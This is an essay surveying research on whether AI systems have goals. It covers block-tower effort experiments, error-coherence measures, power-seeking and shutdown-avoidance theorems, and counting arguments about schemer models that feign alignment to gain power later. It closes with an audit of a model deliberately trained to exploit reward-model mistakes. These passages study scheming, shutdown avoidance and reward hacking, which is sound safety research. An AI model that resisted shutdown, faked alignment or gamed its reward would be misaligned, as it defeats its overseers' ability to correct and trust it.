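In one of the experiments, a model was given three, four or five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of about a tenth of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers to work out how well it would do if it measured as carefully when building. They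 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor tower without taking them. No model scored as fully goal-directed on this task, although the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. Longer conversations do not seem to explain most of the drop. When Everitt and colleagues led Google's models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves.

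In another task, the models had to arrange the blocks into two towers of similar height, this time with obstacles. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and 20% of the status updates included an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others at the full task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in both settings but still scored very high for goal-directedness, because they used nearly all of their ability in the full task.

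The most direct test of persistence used a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed when it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. Willingness to rebuild matched the goal-directedness scores except in the Gemini models, which were three of the eight tested, so this is fairly weak support for a single underlying trait. Counting repeated attempts can also mislead, because weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and measured the same block over and over, which can look like determination.

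Christiano's point that prompts control a model's goal seems to apply less well to its effort. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but still fell well short of what it could have built. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

The observer also chooses the goal in these experiments. Everitt and colleagues scored the models only on the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once could be weakly pursuing a tall tower or strongly pursuing brevity, and they didn't test for the second possibility. Their results do show that a model can have the skill for a task without making a full effort, which is a problem for treating success as a direct measure of wanting. But these models are now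 old, and they were tested without scaffolds. Models that can do a day's work may use more of their ability, or they may just be more skilled.

### Consistent and scattered failures

A system that persistently pursued the wrong target would tend to fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at whether today's models fail like that or are more of a "hot mess", whose failures serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They then calculated:

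> error = bias² + variance
>
> error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time. A score near 1 means that nearly all of its error is scatter. For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed in each run. Three imaginary models show how the score behaves when there are ten such tests:

| Model | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
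|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the same five tests in every run | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test in half of its runs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Passes each test in 99% of its runs | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Longer reasoning and longer sequences of actions went with more scattered errors. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because a model's longer attempts at the same question had clearly higher error-incoherence than its shorter ones, despite similar accuracy. This resembles the difference between the first two rows of the table, so it is a real finding about the pattern of failure.

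The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, bias fell faster than variance. The team interpreted this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

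They concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the work, they gave the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from February 2026, points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, and questions why that should be reassuring. The third row of the table has the same problem. That model almost never fails, and if its task were to break into a bank's computers, the scatter in its rare failures would not protect the bank. The critique also objects that a small network misses the lowest point because it lacks ability, not because it is pursuing a different target, so its bias is a poor measure of misalignment. A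 member of the "Hot Mess" team conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and that parts of the write-up overstated the work's implications for alignment.

Bias exists only relative to a target, so Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they believe training had not meaningfully pushed the models towards wrong ones. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. So their experiments provide little evidence about a model that has learned a wrong target well.

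Scatter between runs doesn't rule out persistence within a run either. An agent might settle on a different wrong target each time and pursue each one past every obstacle. It could also pursue one target by different routes, like a burglar who tries the window on Monday and the back door on Tuesday. His behaviour will look scattered to someone who records which entrance he used, but consistent to someone who records whether he got in.

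## Power-seeking theorems: what changes when states are described differently

Several mathematical results about power-seeking depend on how finely someone divides up the possible outcomes. They try to establish instrumental convergence rigorously by counting possible goals and showing that most of them favour staying switched on and keeping options open. But someone must first list the outcomes that the goals could be about, and a different list can give a different count.

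*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best known of these results. Rohin Shah, a co-author, later asked what justifies forecasts of new behaviour.

### Swapping rewards between states

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function assigns a number to every state, which the agent collects on each visit. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy would collect more reward. These models often represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so an agent that enters it collects the same reward forever.

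Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages ½. In a state where it can settle in either of two places, it picks the better one, and the average rises to ⅔. Power in this sense is a property of the state, so an agent can have it whether or not it wants it.

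Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions favour keeping options open by taking any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If a rearrangement makes shutdown the best state to end up in, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay makes that other state the best. Every rearrangement that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that doesn't, so those that favour shutdown can't be a majority.

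This argument covers a wide range of environments for agents that care about their long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. For agents that care more about the near future, the proof needs environments with much stricter symmetries. The theory also has some harmless consequences. For example, a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase straight away, because that would close off options.

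Like the claim that certain things help with most goals, the theorem could be true even if no machine had a goal. It also avoids Sharadin's problem about baselines, because it always compares two stated options. To forecast a system's behaviour from the theorem, we must also assume that the system will act roughly as if it were maximising some reward function, and that this function rewards shutdown no more than a typical rearrangement of it would. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

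### One shutdown or three

An example of my own shows how much depends on the list of states. A cleaning robot can end its day in the kitchen, in the garage, in the hall or switched off. If the rewards for these four endings are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward. A robot that maximises reward therefore avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. The same fraction holds without a random draw, because any four different rewards can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways, and 18 of those give the highest reward to an ending other than shutdown.

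Now suppose the robot can switch itself off with its arm raised, lowered or folded, and someone lists these as three states, each with its own independent reward. Three of the six endings are now shutdowns, so the robot avoids shutdown in only half of cases. With 97 arm positions, it would avoid shutdown in 3 cases out of 100.

| How someone lists the endings | The robot avoids shutdown in |
|---|---|
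| One shutdown, three others | 3 cases out of 4 |
| Three shutdowns the robot can choose between, three others | 1 out of 2 |
| Three shutdowns that chance decides between, three others | 5 out of 6 |
| One shutdown, and one ending called "still running" | 1 out of 2 |
| Every ending divided by arm position, with a free choice | 3 out of 4 |

Chance makes shutdown less attractive because the robot can't pick its favourite arm position. It has to accept the average of three rewards, which is less likely to be the highest on the list. (The figure of 5 out of 6 assumes that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each arm position is equally likely.)

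A defender of the theorem has a good answer to some of this. Whether the robot can choose its arm position is a causal fact that anyone can check, and a list that includes choices the robot doesn't have is wrong. The difference between a machine that is off and one that is running is also real, because the first can do nothing more, while the second can still bring about many different things and can usually be switched off later.

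But the arm positions in the example are physically real, and the robot can choose between them. Almost any outcome can be divided further in this way, so physical reality doesn't tell us where to stop. The division matters only if the robot's rewards could differ between positions. If all three shutdowns always have the same reward, the figure goes back to 3 out of 4. Whether training could produce a robot that cares how its arm is folded is an empirical question. Brown and Young's maze experiments measured something similar by estimating how far an agent's preference for one object carried over to objects of a similar shape or colour.

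Thorstad makes a related objection by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then developers could easily remedy the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that answer, but he thinks it gives up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

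I think a defender of the power-seeking theorems can still rely on counting, as long as the count includes only differences between states that training could teach a system to care about. But the theorems can then no longer be applied without finding out what those differences are.

This is an old difficulty with the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The difficulty would arise even if every machine had one true goal, because a forecaster who didn't know the goal would still have to decide which candidates to treat as equally likely. An objective goal would settle which outcomes a particular machine distinguishes, but so would its dispositions, since one could offer the robot a choice of arm positions and see whether it consistently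 took the same one.

### Dice that seek power

Real systems are rarely optimal at anything, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It considers any procedure that turns a setting, which could be a reward function or just a number, into an outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if any setting that leads to the first set can be rearranged to lead to the second. If there are *n* ways to do this and they never produce the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

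In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the game can end at the ghost, an apple or a cherry. An agent that maximises reward is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, because swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's changes which one it goes to. A procedure that takes a number from one to six, goes to the ghost if the number is one, and otherwise goes to the fruit is also retargetable. A procedure that always goes to the ghost is not.

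The number-reading procedure ends up with the fruit on five settings out of six, and in that sense it "tends to seek power", though nobody would say that it wants to survive. This version of the premise therefore attributes no goal to anything. It relies only on what the procedure would do with other settings, which anyone can test by changing them. But the conclusion is also weak, because the procedure would not look for a way round a wall built between Pac-Man and the fruit.

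For a trained system, the procedure is the whole training process, and the setting is the reward function the developers supply. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure from a series of deadly rooms. An early method called DQN can't learn to leave the first room whatever the rewards are, so developers can't retarget it to later rooms. A method that explores better might learn to fetch a key from the first room when keys are worth more than swords, and to leave for a sword when swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect useful methods to be retargetable, because a method that can train a system for many tasks produces different results when the reward changes.

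Christiano's travel planner is also retargetable, which he found reassuring because people choose the request. The theorem is consistent with his view because it describes what happens on most settings, and people don't choose settings at random. It becomes worrying when a system ends up with a setting that nobody chose, as the CoinRun agent in effect did when it learned to go right.

Even with retargetability, the predictions depend on how outcomes are described, as Turner and Tadepalli's own example shows. The player in Montezuma's Revenge starts with five possible actions. Suppose that all of them are fatal except climbing down the ladder. If rewards attach to the first action, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards favour a fatal action as favour the ladder. If rewards attach to what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most rearrangements favour the ladder, because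 far more screens are possible for a player who is still alive. Whether most agents are predicted to die or survive therefore depends on what the rewards attach to, even though the game and the danger are the same.

The defender's reply is stronger here than it was for the robot's arm, because rewarding a system's actions and rewarding their results are different kinds of training, and developers know which one they are using. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful in practice. Many real arrangements fall between the two, such as the proposal to have a reviewer rate each hour of a model's work by how useful it looks.

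Turner and Tadepalli reintroduce goals when they apply the theorem to advanced systems. They speculate that such a system may be optimising goals represented inside it, and that different rewards in training would give it different goals. The theorem only needs different rewards to produce systems that behave differently in new situations, which can be stated without mentioning goals. But internal goals would explain why a system would bring about outcomes that training never rewarded, and without them defenders of the risk argument need another explanation.

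### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study how training affects how likely an agent is to seek power. They define the "training-compatible goal set" as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

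This is close to the earlier argument about ten goals that all fit a system's training. There need not be a fact about which goal the agent really has, since any goal in the set is enough if it predicts what the agent does next. But the argument assumes that some goal in the set will keep predicting the agent's behaviour after training, an assumption Shah questioned.

It also matters what an agent does instead of shutting down. If the cleaning robot has a single shutdown state and training has fixed its reward for the kitchen at 0.9, with the other three rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, it avoids shutdown in about 91% of cases, up from 75%. But in 73% of all cases it does so by going to the kitchen, as its owner intended. (This calculation doesn't reproduce Krakovna and Kramar's proof.) That behavior leads to a conflict with people only if someone wants the robot off while the kitchen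 is still dirty and the robot can act to prevent that.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what one could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires were a random sample of all possible desires. His answer depends on how much each outcome includes. In a "small world" decision, outcomes leave out what the agent did, so two different actions can lead to the same outcome. In a "grand world" decision, the outcome includes what the agent did, and the agent can have desires about that too.

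Gallow notes that many formal studies of instrumental convergence, including Turner and colleagues', start with small worlds. He thinks grand worlds are the right choice for arguments about catastrophe, because real agents live in one. For example, suppose Sia wants to calculate digits of pi and could take a break to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful. A small world might leave out the possibility that she would rather not interrupt her calculations.

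Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three actions available in a grand world, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen. He does find biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. The cleaning robot showed the first bias by becoming less likely to choose shutdown once chance decided its arm position. But Gallow argues that none of these biases amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. For instance, if Sia is very disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than destroying her.

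In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. He accepts that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and tries to supply one. He represents a position by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. He then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility with a randomly chosen utility function. The distribution over utility functions treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities in advance, and makes it almost certain that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

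If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, this agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose that position with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. More money or computing power might have roughly this effect if it made the agent better at achieving every possible goal.

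Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. A surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. He says this involves "a modicum of idealization", and Gallow's distinction shows where the idealisation is. If the outcomes record whether the agent still exists, then being destroyed and sitting idle lead to different outcomes. The surviving agent's set of lotteries then no longer includes the destroyed agent's lottery, so the proof doesn't apply.

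The two are closer than this suggests, since Gallow also finds that Sia leans towards having more choices later. They differ over how much of what we ordinarily call power this tendency covers. Tarsney's broader definition, which depends only on the shape of the set of outcomes an agent can reach and not on which outcomes they are, gives a weaker result. Suppose an agent can take a fixed lottery with a ½ chance of tea, a ⅓ chance of coffee and a ⅙ chance of water, or choose between two other lotteries with the same chance of water. One gives a ⅓ chance of tea and a ½ chance of coffee, and the other gives a ⅙ chance of tea and a ⅔ chance of coffee. On the broader definition, the choice of two confers more power. But an agent that prefers tea takes the fixed lottery and an agent that prefers coffee doesn't, so the odds are still even, because the extra option only helps agents that would have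 turned down the fixed lottery anyway.

Tarsney also proves that no useful definition of power can rank every pair of options. When a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do, one can't predict what an agent will do without knowing more about its goals. He thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense on his definitions, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would have every lottery that a weaker position offers. In a grand world, though, an agent might want people to have stayed in charge all along, and no amount of power it seized could give it that outcome. Developers would presumably like to train systems to care about outcomes like this.

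### Objections that don't depend on the list of outcomes

Other objections would apply even if every machine had one true goal and everyone agreed on how to list the states. Thorstad says that the theorems don't prove what the argument for catastrophe needs, which is that systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this result belongs at a later stage of the argument, where it would explain why people couldn't just switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, as an extrapolation, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

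Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the same objection to the other two theorems. A defender can reply that shutdown avoidance matters in itself, because an agent that won't let people switch it off has already taken some control from them. That is true, but losing some control is much less severe than permanent disempowerment.

Gallow, too, distinguishes between having resources and trying to get them. If Sia wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery. People have told him that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence, but he answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about Sia's desires. Tarsney's result about risk helps only a little here, because although his random agent would give something up for a position that was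 better in every direction, the amount could be tiny.

Philosophers also disagree about goal preservation, which is on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds a bias towards it, while *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Both sides assume that agents have goals, so their dispute would be clearest if goals were objective.

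Thorstad's most important objection is that rearranging a system's values tells us little about the system. He asks us to imagine that he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show that he could easily have become one, or that he is lucky not to have. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks the same would be true of a superintelligent system that training had shaped reasonably well.

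He adds in the 2024 paper that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgement. He also objects that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but unable to respond to moral reasons. This objection is not quite right, because a reward function can assign a very low number to any outcome in which people are harmed. The theorems cover agents with such reward functions, but count them as no more common than agents whose reward functions assign the same numbers to outcomes in a different order.

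Defenders can reply to the point about the old lady that Thorstad knows he couldn't easily have been a robber because he knows a great deal about how upbringing shapes people, and that nobody knows nearly as much about how training shapes machines. Training does sometimes produce a system with rearranged values, as it did with the CoinRun agent, although slightly more varied training made that agent much more likely to go after the coin. The theorems give every rearrangement the same weight, so finding out which ones are likely would require studying cases like this.

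## Hidden goals: the argument that a model may only pretend to be aligned

The power-seeking theorems count possible goals whether or not those goals would survive training. A narrower argument counts only the goals that would make a model behave well in training. Two models could get the same high marks on every training task, one because it has learned to be helpful and the other because it predicts that high marks will put it in a better position to pursue a different goal later. Their training records would be identical, so any difference between them would have to be in their internals or in how they would act in other situations.

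Researchers could expose the CoinRun agent by moving the coin. A test like that is much less likely to expose the second model, a schemer, because it has the same reason to do well on tests as it had in training. Observed behaviour therefore supports this argument less than it supports any other version of the risk argument, so this version has to rely more on facts about internal structure and untested dispositions.

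In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as a model that understands how it is being trained and aims for high reward to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimated a chance of about 25% that developers would produce a schemer if they used standard methods to train a model somewhat above human level on long and varied real-world tasks. He assumed that the model would be coherently goal-directed and know its own situation.

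### More schemers than saints

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as one whose premise is that some space contains far more Xs than Ys, and whose conclusion is that we will probably get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each training episode. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as getting the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, since any of these might give it a reason to collect coins now and gain power later. There are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. This assumes that scheming would help the model achieve its goal,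 for instance because doing well in training stops training from changing that goal.

Carlsmith reports this "strict" version but doesn't rely on it. Suppose we want to guess where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which cuisine he prefers, it's unclear how much that ratio should matter, because he may like Mexican food enough to seek it out. Training may likewise favour one class of models over another.

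A large number of schemer-like goals can also be easier to overcome than it looks. Engineers build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Carlsmith gives a made-up example with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of training could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would overcome those odds, and a large training run might have more than a million. The example shows why the strength of selection matters more than the number of schemer-like goals.

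He gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a good account of why training would avoid all of them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is unprincipled. The number of ways still matters to it, because he wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility that a model performs well in order to get its developers a pay rise.

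In the usual story, once a model has started scheming, its final goal has no effect on how it behaves in training. Carlsmith notes that training might then do nothing to keep the goal fixed, so the goal could drift from one schemer-like goal to another. So the argument needs the model's good behaviour to depend on some calculation about what comes later, but it doesn't need a fact about whether the model's goal is really paperclips or staples.

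### The networks that learned to add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against both versions in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They began with a parody of counting arguments. A network that has learned its training examples could do almost anything on new ones, and only a tiny fraction of those possibilities are correct. Counting the possibilities would therefore imply that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits, meaning it fits its training examples but fails on others.

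One example is a network trained to add numbers of up to four digits. It trained on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that get those 992 sums right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get most other sums wrong, but the network still learned to add.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, so such bad networks are possible. Yet ordinary training, starting from the same sort of network, produced one that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

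Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which caused the trouble with the cleaning robot's arm. They point out that it fails even for dice if one describes the outcomes finely enough. A die could come to rest at any angle, but it almost never balances on a corner. They conclude that the probability that scheming arises spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended the argument in a more mathematical form, replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the ways of building them. Suppose a network's memory holds 20 bits. A simple rule that covers every case takes 6 bits, and the other 14 can be anything, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 settings of the memory implement the rule. Memorising the training examples takes 12 bits and leaves 8 to determine what happens in other cases, which gives only 2⁸ = 256 settings. Each of those 256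 settings may fail to learn the rule in a different way, but the rule still has 64 times as many settings as all of them combined. By this count, networks that learn to add are more common than networks that memorise.

This is a good defence of counting, but it doesn't establish what the count for schemers would be. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the actual settings of a neural network, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it effectively. He also said he had no airtight argument that deception was likely.

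In reply, Carlsmith agreed that his hazy argument would once have given overfitting a substantial probability, but he didn't think that would have been unreasonable before anyone had the evidence. Suppose a town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week. We were wrong to expect him to see a film, but we haven't learned much about where he eats. To infer that networks don't scheme from the fact that they don't overfit, one has to name something that training favours and that schemers lack.

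I think Carlsmith is right about this, and that the parody can't support a figure as low as 0.1% by itself. Belrose and Pope do offer other reasons. They say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues. Carlsmith suggests another reason, that scheming takes extra thought. He supposes that a network can take at most 10,000 steps in a row for each input, and that working out why it should do well in training uses ten of them, or about 0.1%. A schemer might need less capacity because its goal is simpler, but he estimates that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's capacity, or 0.0001%. He calls this a toy calculation, and the two percentages measure different resources. Still, it is the right sort of argument,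 because someone could check it against real networks.

### Is there a slot for the goal?

Counting goals this way suggests a picture of a model with a slot that stores its goal and an engine that pursues whatever goal is stored there. Suppose the slot holds 8 bits, enough for 256 possible goals. One of them makes the model honest and the other 255 make it scheme. If scheming needed no extra machinery, schemers would outnumber honest models by 255 to 1. But each extra bit of machinery that scheming needs halves the number of settings left for schemers. With 8 extra bits, schemers and honest models would be about equally common, and with 10 there would be about four honest models for every schemer.

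If the network has no slot for a goal, there is no list of 256 goals to count. The second part of Belrose and Pope's argument attacks "goal realism", the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. On the opposite view, "goal reductionism", a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal. They name Dennett as holding a view of this kind.

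They brought this up because the philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed saving the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is explanatorily fundamental. If goals were more fundamental than behaviour, one could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and so keep the argument for scheming while rejecting the parody. Belrose later explained that the section was "an argument in the alternative", meaning that anyone who already rejects the principle can skip it.

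They doubt that training would produce a slot. An engine that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts specific to its current task. They note that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal sits in a slot and a separate engine pursues it, from a "messy" kind that emerges from many habits, impulses and patterns of attention. He suspects that people are somewhere in between, since they can plan for a task they have never done before but also eat biscuits without deciding to. Messiness might make scheming harder. He imagines an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to donate the wages. She would probably do the job worse than someone who loved it, because her compassion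 would interfere. Similarly, a messy model that only pretended to care about its tasks might perform worse than one that did care, and training would then select against it.

He also thinks that a schemer may need to be more goal-directed than its tasks require. We can describe an ordinary model by saying only that it gets high reward in training, but calling a model a schemer means claiming that it gets high reward *because* of a long-term calculation.

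Even so, he doesn't accept that goals are only summaries of behaviour. If someone buys a plane ticket because she wants to go to New York, her representation of being there helps explain why she bought it. A model that reasoned as strategically as she does would also have goals that are more than summaries of its behaviour, whatever philosophers decide about the ultimate nature of goals.

Belrose and Pope borrow another example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and one could equally say that it snaps at small black dots. As long as the dots are nearly always flies, evolution can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which aim the frog has, but Belrose and Pope disagree. They think evolution and training only have to produce systems that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter".

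One reader replied that birth rates had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China. The behaviour that people evolved led them to reproduce in past environments, but they now live in different ones. That is a fair objection, and reductionists can accept it without believing in goal slots. They can deny that there is a fact about what the frog is after and still not know what it will do when someone throws it a black bead.

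### Search without scheming, scheming without search

One way to make "has a goal" a fact about a system's insides is to define it by the program the system runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) takes this approach, and it also gave the idea of scheming its modern form. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search through possibilities. A learned optimiser is a network that training has turned into an optimiser.

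Soares and Shah's team used definitions that concern only what a system does. Under the 2019 definition, by contrast, if two systems act alike in every situation but only one of them searches, only that one is an optimiser.

Belrose and Pope argue that even a real internal objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate several surgical plans and a second network to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system then picks the plan with the lowest estimate, so it is roughly a learned optimiser whose explicit objective is a low lawsuit score. Belrose and Pope think that if it considered vastly more plans, it would be more likely to pick one that the second network wrongly rates as safe than to start blackmailing administrators into cancelling operations. For example, it might pick a plan in which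 the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, because the safe plans the second network learned from involved a lot of cleaning.

John Wentworth thinks that training favours general-purpose search because one search procedure can replace many separate solutions. One of the essay's two authors answered that search inside a network is "almost always benign", and that the grasping kind of goal pursuit people worry about doesn't require it.

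Another reader objected that more planning can take a system far from its habits. The game-playing program AlphaZero began with random moves and reached superhuman Go by planning and then learning from its plans. I think AlphaZero differs from the hospital system in where its score comes from. AlphaZero works out the consequences of its moves from the rules of the game, which also determine who wins, so extra search tends to find better moves. The hospital system scores a plan by its resemblance to old plans, so extra search finds closer imitations of them. A hospital system with an accurate model of what causes lawsuits would be more like AlphaZero, and more worrying.

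So an inspector can't tell whether a network is dangerous just by checking whether it contains a search procedure. The inspector would also want to know what the search can consider, how it scores strange options and how much the result controls what the system does. The CoinRun critic illustrates the last point, since its estimates peaked at a wall that the agent ran straight through.

### Looking for goals inside networks

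Researchers often look for information inside a network by training a probe, a small program that predicts some property from the network's activations, the numbers it produces as it runs. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained some models with sparse feedback, which they took as a sign of goal-directedness, and others with dense feedback, then trained probes to tell the two groups apart. Such a probe might show how a model was trained, but we would still need to show that sparse feedback makes a model goal-directed, and the probe wouldn't reveal what the goal was.

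Rajcic and Søgaard ran a test to show how badly probing can fail. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple tasks that required sorting points into two groups. They then used a probe to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With enough networks to give a reliable result, neither this probe nor a more complicated one did better than chance. They concluded that networks don't directly encode their goals, and that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

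That conclusion is much too strong for the experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the probes. A network's units can usually swap places without changing what the network does, so two networks that do the same thing can have weights that look unrelated. The information must have been in the weights, because they determine how a network sorts points. Anyone could have fed each network a few well-chosen points and seen which task it had learned. Sorting points is also a limited kind of goal, since it involves nothing like overcoming obstacles to reach an outcome.

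They have a better objection to relying on internals alone. A mouse might search for cheese while representing only something yellow. An inspector who found "yellow" inside the mouse would also need to know that the yellow things in its world are cheese to say what it will eat.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a larger and more successful study. The researchers deliberately gave a language model an objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The objective was to exploit mistakes made by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model that reward models make certain mistakes, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had only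 read about. Three teams found the objective by studying the model's internal activity, its behaviour in unusual conversations and its training data. The fourth team, which couldn't see the weights or the training data, did not find it.

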